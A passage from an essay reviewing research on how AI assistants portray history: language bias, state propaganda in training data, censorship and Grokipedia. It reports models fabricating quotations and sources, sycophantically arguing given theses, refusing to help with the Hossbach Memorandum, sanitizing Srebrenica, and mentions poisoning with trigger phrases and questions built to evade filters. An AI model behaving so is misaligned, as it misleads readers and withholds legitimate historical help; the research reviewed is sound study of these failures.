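How alike the answers are also depends on the form of the question. Wright and colleagues asked for essays, which leave room for dozens of claims, while Peter and colleagues often asked for the best solution in one sentence. A model that can produce hundreds of facts about the fall of the Berlin Wall may still give the same cause every time a user asks for the most important one. Even in the essays, a few claims dominated. For the Berlin Wall and three other topics, the fifth most common claim appeared only about half as often as the most common one.

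Each model's answers can also become more varied while different models remain very similar to one another. Suppose two companies' models made the same 100 claims about the Partition of India in 2023 and make the same 500 today. Each model would be five times as diverse, but a reader would still gain nothing by asking the second one. Wright and colleagues scored each model separately, so their results don't show how much the models' claims overlap.

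This overlap determines how well competition between assistants protects against omissions. A second assistant, like a second speaker, fills gaps only if it includes facts that the first leaves out. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that assistants are not independent, but the study measured how similar their answers were overall, not which facts they shared. Wright and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers could calculate the overlap for the historical topics without asking a model any new questions.

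## How a model arrives at its account of the past

An assistant's answer about the invention of radio depends on which documents have been digitized, how often each version of the story appears in the training data, which language the user writes in, what the developers rewarded in post-training, and what a web search finds. Any of these can slant the answer without anyone intending it. Assistants from competing companies may leave out the same facts because they draw on many of the same sources.

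### A diary that nobody had put online

Most people who left a record of the past, unlike Marconi and Popov, don't appear on any web page. In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (2026), Jordan Sand, who teaches Japanese history at Georgetown University, describes asking three assistants about one such person, Setsuko S., a 16-year-old schoolgirl in wartime Japan. Sand gives students a paragraph from her diary. Setsuko was in the Japanese countryside in August 1944 when she read in a newspaper about Japanese civilians who killed themselves as American troops captured the island of Saipan. She wrote that she wanted to become a woman no weaker than those civilians. Her family printed the diary privately in 2019, and it isn't online.

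Sand asked Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek what Setsuko had written about Saipan in her diary. Only DeepSeek said it knew of no such record. ChatGPT made up quotations. Gemini described her as a typist on Saipan, took the diary's opening words from an unidentified Japanese soldier, and reported that her pride had turned into "profound disillusionment". When Sand asked for sources, ChatGPT and Gemini made up more material.

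The real diary shows a girl who believed her government's propaganda and embellished it. Gemini instead described the kind of witness a reader of English-language accounts of the battle would expect. In Aleida Assmann's terms, the diary belongs to the archive, and Gemini filled the gap with material from the canon. A library catalog without the diary would have shown no entry. Sand is reluctant to generalize from one quick test, which can't show how often this happens.

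An assistant can also leave out things that are well documented. In *The Presence of Absence* (2026), Lorna Waddington, a historian at the University of Leeds, compares training data to an archive, because both depend on earlier decisions about what to record, digitize and trust. In June 2025 she asked four leading models to explain effective forest management. All four omitted Indigenous methods, which environmental scholars have described extensively, and a newer model did the same in March 2026. The models described these methods once she pointed out the omission, so they had learned about them.

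### How often each version appears

A model learns to repeat common patterns in its training data, which should favor famous names over obscure ones. Guey and colleagues tested this in June 2026 with 21 disputed inventions and discoveries. They asked eleven models (five American, five Chinese and one European) questions in twelve languages, and used other models to sort the 75,896 answers. About 60 percent treated the credit as an open question, and another 35 percent named a main inventor but mentioned a rival or a dispute. Only 4.6 percent presented a single name as settled fact.

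That figure is low partly because more than four in five questions named two candidates, as in "Popov or Marconi?", rather than being open, as in "Who invented the radio?". Models gave a single name as settled fact in 11.2 percent of answers to open questions and 3.1 percent of answers to questions that named two candidates. Someone who has never heard of Popov can only ask the open question, so the higher figure better reflects what that person would read.

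The share of answers that presented a single name as settled fact also varied by invention. It was 0.8 percent for radio, 16.2 percent for the liquid-fuel rocket and 23.6 percent for insulin. Frederick Banting of Canada usually gets the credit for insulin, and the Romanian scientist Nicolae Paulescu is much less well known. The disputes with the most one-sided answers tended to involve a famous claimant from the English-speaking world and less famous rivals from elsewhere.

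Guey and colleagues couldn't inspect the training data, so they couldn't count how often each name occurs in it. Nearly all the answers about radio were less one-sided than a textbook that credits a single inventor.

### The language of the question

In the same study, the language of the question made the most difference for Popov, whom the models named 37 percentage points more often in Russian. They named Bi Sheng, who printed with movable type four centuries before Gutenberg, 19 points more often in Chinese, and the Brazilian aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont 15 points more often in Portuguese. But they named Marconi, Alexander Graham Bell, Isaac Newton and the Wright brothers in 98 to 100 percent of answers, whatever the language.

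A Russian speaker who asks about radio will therefore almost always read about Marconi and usually about Popov too, while an English speaker is more likely to miss Popov. Asking in Russian adds Popov to the international account instead of replacing that account with a national one.

Guey and colleagues also adjusted for the length of the answers, the form of the question and the fame of the claimants. Asking in the language associated with an inventor's country still raised that inventor's odds of appearing by about 80 percent. An inventor who would otherwise appear in half of the answers would then appear in about 64 percent.

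The obvious explanation is that Russian texts mention Popov more often. As a rough check, the researchers accounted for the length of each inventor's Wikipedia article in each language, and the effect hardly shrank. But the length of one encyclopedia article is a poor measure of how much people have written about Popov in Russian, so the explanation could still be right.

The language of a question can also affect answers on more sensitive subjects. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) had versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini evaluate twenty statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages, and found that their assessments could change with the language. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) found near-perfect agreement across languages about Ottoman rule and the Holocaust in Romania. But answers in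 Russian often differed from the rest on the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, and answers in Hungarian differed on the population of Transylvania, which Hungary lost after the First World War. Some of this variation probably comes from the source texts. *Framing War Across Languages* (2026) cites growing evidence that Wikipedia's language editions cover the same conflicts differently.

Not every study finds a large effect of language. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026), models scored the power of state and society throughout different countries' histories. Translating the instructions changed the scores little for the five countries tested. This may be because the models often reasoned in English even when instructed in another language. A score also leaves less room for national differences than an essay does, because the model doesn't have to choose whom to mention.

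### Genocide denial in five languages

The effects of scarce text and a less common language can combine. *From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial* (Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five leading models of 2024 would accept genocide deniers' claims. Specialists wrote nine yes-or-no questions about each of four cases: the Holocaust, the famine in Soviet Ukraine, the Khmer Rouge's killings in Cambodia and the genocide in Rwanda. One question was whether Jews had invented the Holocaust for financial and political profit. The researchers asked each question in English and in German, Ukrainian, Khmer or French, depending on the case. The models answered 37 of 370 questions incorrectly.

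The models made only 7 errors in 180 answers on the two European cases. They made 20 errors on Cambodia, 18 of them in Khmer, and about a third of all the Khmer answers were wrong. Some blamed the Vietnamese for the genocide or described the Khmer Rouge as patriots who had made minor mistakes. The French model Mixtral could barely handle Khmer and answered one question with "Angkor Wat", the name of a temple.

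Khmer makes up about 0.12 percent of web content, and English about 20 percent. But Ukrainian makes up only 0.44 percent, and the models did about as well in Ukrainian as in English. A model may not need much text in a language to answer basic questions correctly in it, at least about an event also widely documented in other languages.

The remaining errors concerned Rwanda, and most came from a trick question about whether an international tribunal had convicted the officer Théoneste Bagosora of conspiracy to commit genocide. The tribunal convicted him of genocide but not of conspiracy. Only two of the ten answers were right. A model that gets this wrong has made a legal mistake but hasn't denied the genocide.

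Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova (2026), in *High-Risk Memories?*, report much worse results for atrocities in Ukraine during the Second World War. They asked ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Google's Bard 74 questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and collected 666 answers. Even the best combination of product and language was fully accurate only about half the time. None of ChatGPT's Ukrainian answers about atrocities against Ukrainians was fully correct. More than half of Bard's answers contained inventions, including testimony from witnesses who never existed.

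The researchers collected these answers in September 2023, and Google has since replaced Bard with Gemini. They also asked harder questions than Ulloa and colleagues, including some about little-known massacres. Ulloa and colleagues mostly asked about standard denialist claims, which developers could have anticipated. The two audits suggest that a model can reject a famous lie about a genocide and still get the details of an obscure massacre wrong, but they are too old to show how often the best current models do this.

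### What post-training rewards

Post-training favors answers that people like, and people often like agreement. Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Historical Time?*, found signs of this when they gave eight models the history exam that Polish pupils take at the end of high school. Some essay topics stated a thesis that the writer was expected to argue against. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed to do so in two thirds of its attempts, whereas Claude 3.7 argued against the thesis in 78 percent. Essays on the wrong side still scored almost the same under the marking scheme, averaging 14.68 points out of 15 compared with 14.69 for those on the right side.

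If models treat ordinary questions in the same way, someone who asks why Popov was the true inventor of radio may get an argument for Popov, and someone who asks the same about Marconi may get an argument for Marconi, which would leave both more certain.

Companies also make their models refuse some requests, often to avoid spreading hateful material, but these refusals can also block evidence of Nazi crimes. Waddington gave one assistant a link to the Hossbach Memorandum, the record of a 1937 meeting at which Hitler discussed plans for war. Prosecutors used it at the Nuremberg trials, and undergraduates have studied it for decades. The assistant replied that it could not help. On another occasion, an assistant began to read the record of a conference between Hitler and his commanders, identified its title and date, and then stopped.

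Some models add moral comments that users didn't request. Makhortykh and colleagues found such comments in more than half of ChatGPT's answers in English and Russian, but in only 20 to 25 percent of Bing Chat's. Both products used versions of GPT, so the difference may come from how each company modified the model. Bing Chat's comments also varied by language. More than 60 percent of its answers in Ukrainian condemned atrocities against Ukrainians, but none of its answers in English did. Someone reading in English could get the impression that these atrocities mattered less than others.

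### What a search finds

In 1938 the Nazi publisher Julius Streicher published *Der Giftpilz* ("The Poisonous Mushroom"), an antisemitic children's book by Ernst Hiemer. Waddington asked ChatGPT for the exact publication date, to see how the book fitted into that year's escalating persecution of Jews. ChatGPT wrongly named Streicher as the author. It accepted a correction and, in the same session, pointed to a mention of the book in the diary of Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister. Waddington found the entry in the diary.

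In a later session, ChatGPT said that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. In a third, it linked to what it called a scholarly resource. The link led to a neo-Nazi edition on the Internet Archive whose preface honored the publisher as a martyr.

An expert gains from an exchange like this because she can use the real diary reference and easily discard the rest. Waddington has also used AI to build archival databases in days instead of months, and to find Japanese foreign ministry records that were new to her. But she says that "the failures are visible only to the people who least need the tool." A student might have left with the wrong author, no diary reference and a link to a neo-Nazi book.

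A link helps only readers who open it, and in this case a student who did would have landed on propaganda. Waddington picked these sessions as examples from two and a half years of use, so they don't show how common such failures are. A search turns up many good pages on a well-documented subject like the Berlin Wall, so retrieval can improve an answer about it more easily than an answer about a book that mainly interests historians and neo-Nazis.

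### Accounts that leave out the worst

Sanitization is harder to notice than most of the errors described so far, which are false statements that a reader can look up. A sanitized account mentions an event but softens or omits its damaging facts, for example by calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict".

Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, tried to measure how often models do this. They chose 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions, mostly from the twentieth century. For each event, they wrote a factual account and a revisionist one that a government or political movement had promoted. They asked five models about every event in eleven ways, including a plain question, a textbook chapter, a museum label and a commemorative speech. Three other models judged by majority vote whether each answer was closer to the factual account.

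When the requests were neutral, between 10.6 percent of answers (Grok-3-mini) and 31.6 percent (Mistral-7B, a small model) departed from the factual account. The judges then graded how serious each departure was. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which departed in 11.5 percent of its answers, multiplying that rate by the share in each grade gives roughly this breakdown:

| What the answer did | Share of departures | Share of all answers |
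|---|---|---|
| Presented the revisionist version as true | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Softened or omitted the damaging facts | 54.5% | 6.3% |
| Treated both versions as equally valid | 28.5% | 3.3% |
| Admitted the core facts, with hedging or small errors | 16.2% | 1.9% |

Outright denial was very rare, at about one answer in a thousand. Sanitized answers were more than sixty times as common.

Omissions may do more harm than inventions because they are harder to notice. In one case, a model had to write a museum label about a major industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957. A tank of nuclear waste had exploded near Kyshtym in the Urals, but the model described a dam breach that killed hundreds of people. A curator who looked up the dam would soon discover that the story was false. If the label had mentioned only "an incident at an industrial site", the curator would have found nothing to correct.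 Fact-checkers test the claims in a text, and a sanitized text may contain no false ones, so a reader has to know already what is missing to notice the problem.

Accuracy depended heavily on the form of the request. Social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches departed from the factual account most often, while fact checks and textbook chapters were among the most accurate. This is more reassuring for pupils who ask for a full explanation than for organizations that use AI to write public texts. Some of these failures are due to the task itself, because a 280-character post has to leave out nearly everything and a debate has to present both sides.

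The results also varied by country. Models departed from the factual account in 38 percent of answers about Guinea, where the dictator Sékou Touré ruled until 1984, compared with 11 percent for Germany and 12 percent for Russia and the Soviet Union. Each of these figures is based on at least 50 events, but the highest rate, 53 percent for Iran, is based on only one. Ortu and colleagues suggest that a shortage of good sources in English may explain such gaps between countries.

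The exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern. For GPT-4.1-mini, one judge found departures in 8 percent of answers and another in 28 percent. Five people checked a sample of 30 answers, and the judges' majority vote matched theirs in 86 percent of cases. The 14 percent disagreement is higher than Grok-3-mini's departure rate, so the true rates for the better models could be quite different. No professional historians helped write the reference accounts, and the researchers tested small and medium-sized models instead of the leading ones.

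### When the user asks for the false version

Ortu and colleagues also pushed models toward the revisionist account, for example by asking them to write from a patriotic perspective or to defend a country against false accusations. Departures from the factual account then rose to between 80.7 percent (GPT-4.1-mini) and 96.9 percent (Mistral-7B), which the researchers call a systemic failure.

Some people have good reasons to ask a model for a false or slanted account of the past. A novelist may need a speech for a Stalinist official, and a teacher may want sample propaganda for pupils to analyze. They know what they are asking for, and refusing them would make a model less useful without protecting anyone. Other users sincerely believe the false version and ask a model to expose the "truth" behind the accepted one. A good librarian would help these users find material but would also tell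 them that the evidence is against them.

The audience also matters, because people who read a museum label or a textbook chapter never saw the request behind it. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026) gives an example about Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys in July 1995. International courts have ruled that this was genocide. A user asked Grok 4 to revise a summary in more neutral language and to present the genocide as a question that scholars still debate. Grok 4 changed the title to "The Srebrenica Events of July 1995" and moved the word "genocide" to a later section, as one interpretation among others.

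This user asked for neutrality rather than a lie, and the result is a sanitized account that looks balanced. Complying with such a request is a failure, because later readers would mistake a settled legal finding for an open dispute. Evaluations should therefore test whether a model writes falsehoods into texts that readers will take as fact, which a single compliance rate can't measure.

### Passing an exam and doing research

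Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the leading models of early 2026, scored about 96 percent on the Polish school history exam, compared with an average of 44 percent for the pupils who took it. Most of the other models scored 2 to 11 points lower on Polish history than on world history, but these two did almost equally well on both. Better models may therefore partly overcome the disadvantage of less common subjects.

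Trzoss and colleagues found that the models did best on questions that combined pictures and text, which pupils found hardest. Several models recognized three documents but put them in the wrong order when asked which was the oldest, in some cases because they dated a text by the events it described instead of by when its author was writing. The exam papers and official answers are online, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

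*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets a much harder test. Historians wrote 400 questions about the examinations that selected China's imperial officials for 1,300 years, with a checklist of about 27 points for each answer. The best of 18 models scored 28 out of 100, and about half scored below 15. The models were weakest at integrating different viewpoints, where none earned more than about 23 percent of the available points. Retrieval did not help much, because the collections the software searched contained few good texts on the subject.

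The checklists mostly reward completeness, so a correct but short answer scores badly, and a score of 28 doesn't mean that 72 percent of what the model wrote was false. About twenty history professors and doctoral students also took the test. The best models were competitive with them on questions that required historical reasoning, but did far worse on terms and facts than historians who could consult books.

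The exam covered material that textbooks and websites repeat many times, while the research questions drew on specialist works that are much harder to find online. Most people's questions about the past are closer to the exam, and companies have released stronger models since both tests, so the leading models will probably get most of the basic facts right. But exam questions specify what a good answer must include, and neither test measured what models leave out when nobody tells them what to cover.

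## How governments and owners steer what models say about history

A model can give a slanted account of the past without anyone intending it, but governments and companies can also influence that account deliberately. A government can put large amounts of its own text on the web, where developers collect training data, or make companies legally responsible for what their models write. A model's owner can change its answers directly, and a large customer can demand changes.

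### State media in the training data

The Publicity Department of the Chinese Communist Party writes articles that newspapers across the country print. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran six studies to find out whether such text also affects American models, which the Chinese government doesn't control. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

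They first looked for this text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open dataset that draws on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. They counted a page as a match if it shared many five-word sequences with a state article. About 3.1 million pages, or 1.64 percent, matched. Among pages that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent, depending on the leader or institution. The leaders included Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping, so some of this text probably concerns the past. Only 12 percent of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, which suggests that other websites copied much of the text.

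The matching pages outnumbered pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because it counts copies of state articles anywhere on the web but Wikipedia articles only on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copies of Wikipedia articles too, the ratio fell to 12 to 1.

Companies rarely publish their training data, so the second study looked for traces of state text in commercial models. The researchers took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state media and gave the models the first half of each. The models completed between 3 and 10 percent of the phrases almost word for word, at least as often as they did for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. Those state media phrases were probably in the training data.

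In the third study, the researchers themselves trained copies of Llama 2, a Meta model that had learned from very little Chinese text, on up to 64,000 additional Chinese documents. One copy received scripted articles, another unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar topics, and a third ordinary web pages. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers about China were more favorable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent would mean no change. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After all 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China was a democratic country, while the copy trained on ordinary web pages still answered that it was autocratic.

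The fourth study compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants read pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, translated into one language so they couldn't tell which was which. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese version more favorable to the government 75.3 percent of the time. For other questions, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance. When a model judged the answers instead, the gap was wider for GPT-4o than for GPT-3.5, so a more capable model isn't necessarily less affected. The fifth study found the same tendency in answers to real users' questions.

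The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of its language's speakers. The less free a country's press was, the more the models' answers in its language favored its government compared with their answers in English. The team has since repeated the test with GPT-5.5 for 38 countries and found the same pattern, according to Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*.

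Only the training experiment shows that state text causes more favorable answers, because the researchers changed the text and held everything else constant. It may overstate the effect on commercial models, since the state articles came last in pretraining and later text tends to influence a model more. The fourth and fifth studies show that the language of a question changes the answer, but not why. People may write more warmly about China in Chinese for reasons unrelated to censorship. The comparison between countries is only a correlation, though the pattern disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages. Waight and colleagues argue that state control of the media explains all six results better than anything else. That seems reasonable, but nobody knows how large the effect is in a commercial model.

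The studies measured how favorably models describe governments and leaders, not how they describe past events. A model that praises a political system in one language may also describe that system's history more favorably, but this still needs testing. The Soviet campaign to promote Popov may be an older example of the same mechanism. If the campaign is the reason Russian texts mention him so often, it still influences AI answers more than thirty years after the Soviet Union ended.

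The researchers found no evidence that governments meant to influence models. State media publish for free because they want readers, while many independent newspapers charge for access. The *New York Times* has also sued to keep AI companies from using its articles without payment. Developers who collect freely available text therefore get more of the state's version of events.

### The Pravda network

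The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, seems to target AI models deliberately. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024, when it had more than 190 sites in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the network published over 3.6 million articles that year. It only republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers.

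*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), published a month later, reports a much lower figure. The researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5 percent of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8 percent linked to the network's sites, mostly alongside a warning or a conflicting report. Almost all the links appeared in answers to questions about obscure claims that reputable media had not covered. The researchers call such a gap a data void and conclude that chatbots cite the network mainly when a search finds little else. They also criticize NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to get around safety filters, and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

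The lower figure rests on better-documented methods but only 13 questions, all asked in English on one day. The two explanations are compatible, because a network that publishes millions of articles can fill a gap in coverage before any journalist does. Many past events have similar gaps, and a few dozen pages might be enough to dominate the search results for a little-known massacre.

A company can stop its assistant from retrieving the network's pages by blocking the sites, but text already in the training data is harder to remove. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, found only 37 of the network's English pages in the web archive Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later, still a tiny share of the about 2 billion pages in each monthly release. DFRLab expects these pages to skew future answers, but its own tests show that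 this depends heavily on chance. An older Meta model reproduced a false story about Ukrainian laboratories from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, almost word for word. It reproduced nothing from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages. Many pages from a pro-Chinese network reached the archive empty because the archive's software couldn't run the code that loads their text.

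DFRLab also cites an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to teach a large model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Changing the model's account of a war would probably be much harder.

Developers can filter propaganda out of a model's training data. The Latvian company Tilde removed the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions from its model's training data, and believes it was the first developer to filter out Russian state propaganda in this way. Such a filter protects users from one government's version of events, but the developer has to decide which sources count as propaganda.

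### What Chinese law requires

A Chinese AI company has less freedom to decide what its models say about history. The government's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the country's internet regulator before releasing it. In 2024, 238 services registered. The regulator checks how models answer sensitive questions and can fine or close a company, but it leaves the company to work out the answers.

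Under a technical standard from February 2024, companies must collect at least 500 questions that their model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, including some about China's history and heroes. To pass, the model has to refuse 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. A company therefore can't comply by making its model avoid history altogether, and the model must also give answers that the regulator will accept.

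Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the subjects from events the government had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages the government had blocked. They asked most of the models every question 100 times. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The five American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent.

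When a model refuses to answer, users can at least see that something is missing, but other answers gave no such sign. Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 while imprisoned in China for calling for political reform. One Chinese model described him as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Another answer, about internet censorship, left out the system that blocks foreign websites and described the government as managing the internet "in accordance with the law."

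The two groups of models differed less clearly in their errors than in their refusals. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models in this part of the study, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM were wrong only about 8 percent of the time. An invented biography may also be accidental. Censorship has removed much of the information about Liu from Chinese websites, and a model with little training data about a person may make something up, as Gemini did with the Japanese schoolgirl's diary.

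Pan and Xu caution that their study doesn't establish that the regulations caused the refusals, because they compared existing models at particular times, and those models differ in many ways. Two other comparisons suggest that the regulations played a part. If censored training data were the main cause, the Chinese models should have answered far more often in English, but language made much less difference than where a model was developed. The gap between Chinese and American models also narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model tested in a version that predated the Measures. That timing could explain its openness, but so could its origins in academic research.

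Another comparison suggests that a model's origin matters more than the language of the question. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 answered 99 percent of their questions more favorably to China than GPT-4o did, in both English and Chinese.

Someone who has never heard of Liu has no reason to doubt the invented biography. The restrictions can also affect harmless questions. DeepSeek declined to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because a rock inscription nearby praises Mao.

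Foreign companies that build products on Chinese models may pass on the models' censorship without realizing it. They can remove some of this censorship if the developer lets anyone download the model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 censored topics, but DeepSeek's own app still used the original model.

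### Musk's encyclopedia

Elon Musk, who controls xAI, can change what its model Grok writes without a law. In June 2025 he announced that Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge," adding missing information and deleting errors, and that xAI would then retrain it on the result. He said models learn from too much garbage. His complaint has some merit, since all developers filter their training data, and distortions can survive for years in a widely trusted source, as they did in Wikipedia's articles on the Holocaust in Poland. The AI researcher Gary Marcus replied that the plan was straight out of *1984*. A practical objection is that Grok would have to recognize errors before deleting them, and its judgment depends on the same flawed text and on what xAI rewards in post-training.

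Owners can also intervene on a much smaller scale by changing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation. In May 2025 xAI's assistant, Grok, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt, reversed it, and began to publish the instructions. In the same week, Grok posted that it was skeptical of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. In November 2025 French prosecutors opened an inquiry into another Grok post, which repeated a denialist claim about the gas chambers at Auschwitz. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in France, so the law can also protect an accurate account.

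The nearest thing to Musk's rewritten corpus is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes. xAI launched it in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk considers too left-wing. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected nearly all of its 885,279 articles within three days. More than half carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia, and these stayed very close to the originals. Grok concentrated its rewriting on Wikipedia's best articles, especially biographies and articles on politics, society and history. About 5.5 percent of Grokipedia's articles cited at least one source that Wikipedia's editors had blacklisted, compared with 0.6 percent on Wikipedia. Grokipedia's citations included 42 to the neo-Nazi site Stormfront, a negligible share of the total, while Wikipedia had none.

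The rewriting seems to have changed the tone more than the story. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026), which covers American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories, found that Grokipedia largely describes the same people and groups in the same relationships as Wikipedia, but with more moralizing language and more emphasis on conflict. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which both encyclopedias mostly framed their subjects from the left, with Grokipedia modestly to the right of Wikipedia. That result partly supports Musk's complaint and makes Grokipedia look less radical than its launch suggested.

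Grokipedia's sources differ more from Wikipedia's. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025; updated October 2026) compared 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles with their Grokipedia counterparts. In articles on history and society, academic works made up 36 percent of Wikipedia's citations but only 14 percent of Grokipedia's, which relied more on governments, charities and think tanks. The articles on the Holocaust and the American Revolutionary War were among the most different. Triedman and Mantzarlis had found more academic websites among Grokipedia's most cited sources, but their count of websites missed the scholarly books that Wikipedia's editors often cite.

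Most of these studies measure how much Grokipedia differs from Wikipedia, not how accurate it is. Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, was able to check what it said about his own life. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) reports that one article combined him with a baseball player of the same name, and that the article actually about him contained 32 errors. Wikipedia's article about him had none. But Adair also thinks that Wikipedia's article dwells on trivial events and lacks criticism of his work, and that Wikipedia's editors could learn from Grok's ability to find details in obscure parts of the web.

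Readers can suggest corrections to Grokipedia but can't edit the articles themselves. Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026) quotes an investigation by the website Lawfare, which sampled 34,519 pages and found no decision on any suggestion for about three months. xAI had not announced a pause. Updates resumed in late September. Lawfare also found that xAI had apparently rewritten the whole encyclopedia in March, and that the public log then listed many accepted corrections as rejected, even where the articles still contained them. A historian could not use such a log to work out who had changed an article and why.

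xAI doesn't disclose Grok's training data, so outsiders also can't tell whether it has carried out the second half of Musk's plan by training Grok on Grokipedia.

### The order on "woke AI"

The US federal government has tried to influence models through its purchasing rules. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be truthful and "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity." They must also be neutral and not favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Vendors can meet the second condition by disclosing their system prompts or similar documents. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these rules, the vendor may have to pay to remove the model.

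Supporters of the order can point to Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 produced pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from the Second World War. Google had tuned it to show a range of people and had not made an exception for history. The company stopped Gemini from making pictures of people and admitted that the feature sometimes overcompensated. The order cites similar pictures of popes, Vikings and America's founders. Supporters also argue that taxpayers shouldn't pay for a product that falsifies the past, and that the order leaves companies free to sell whatever they like to other customers.

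Critics reply that the order doesn't define historical accuracy and names only one dogma, which the administration opposes. Four months earlier, Trump had signed another order, *Restoring Truth and Sanity to American History*, to remove "improper ideology" from the Smithsonian museums. An official who applied both orders in the same spirit might treat a frank answer about slavery as biased. Companies may also prefer to sell everyone the same model, so a rule for federal offices could affect the public too.

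Both sides have a point, because whether the clause would do good or harm depends on who judges accuracy. Any historian could judge whether German soldiers in 1943 were Black, but no test of accuracy gives a single answer on how much space a summary of the American founding should give to slavery. The order also forbids only partisan judgments that developers build in intentionally, so it does little about unintended bias. No one seems to have published a measurement of whether the order has changed any model's answers about history.

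### Compared with scissors and textbooks

These methods differ from the older ones in who pays, how many people they reach, who can notice them and how easily someone can undo them:

| Method | Cost | Reach | Visibility | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New encyclopedia pages or textbooks | Printing and years of work | Subscribers, or pupils in one country | Readers can compare editions | Needs another edition |
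| State text on the web | Little extra for a state that publishes it anyway | Models in any country | Very low, since answers rarely show where the slant came from | Hard in a finished model; filters can protect the next one |
| Legal duty | Mostly falls on companies | A country's own models and their users abroad | The law and refusals are visible, altered answers are not | Up to the government, except for models that anyone can download |
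| Owner's instructions | Almost none | All users of one product at once | Low, unless the owner publishes them | Possible within hours |
| Government purchasing | Little for the government | Public offices, perhaps other users | The order is public, companies' adjustments may not be | A later president can revoke the order |

The method that takes the least effort is also the easiest to undo, so an owner could soften an assistant's account of a massacre in the week of its anniversary and restore the old account afterward. Soviet editors could not have done that with a printed encyclopedia. But an owner reaches only the users of one product, who can switch to another, whereas text that a state publishes on the web can affect competing products in the same direction. A government that owned the main assistant, wrote the law and controlled the press could combine these methods.

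Western libraries kept both versions of the Soviet encyclopedia, but an assistant's old answers disappear unless somebody saves them. Researchers have begun saving them, though mostly for other purposes. The answers that Wright and colleagues collected record what models wrote, up to August 2025, about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. Anyone who suspects that a new law or owner has changed a model's account could ask the same questions again and compare the answers.

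## What readers take away from AI accounts of history

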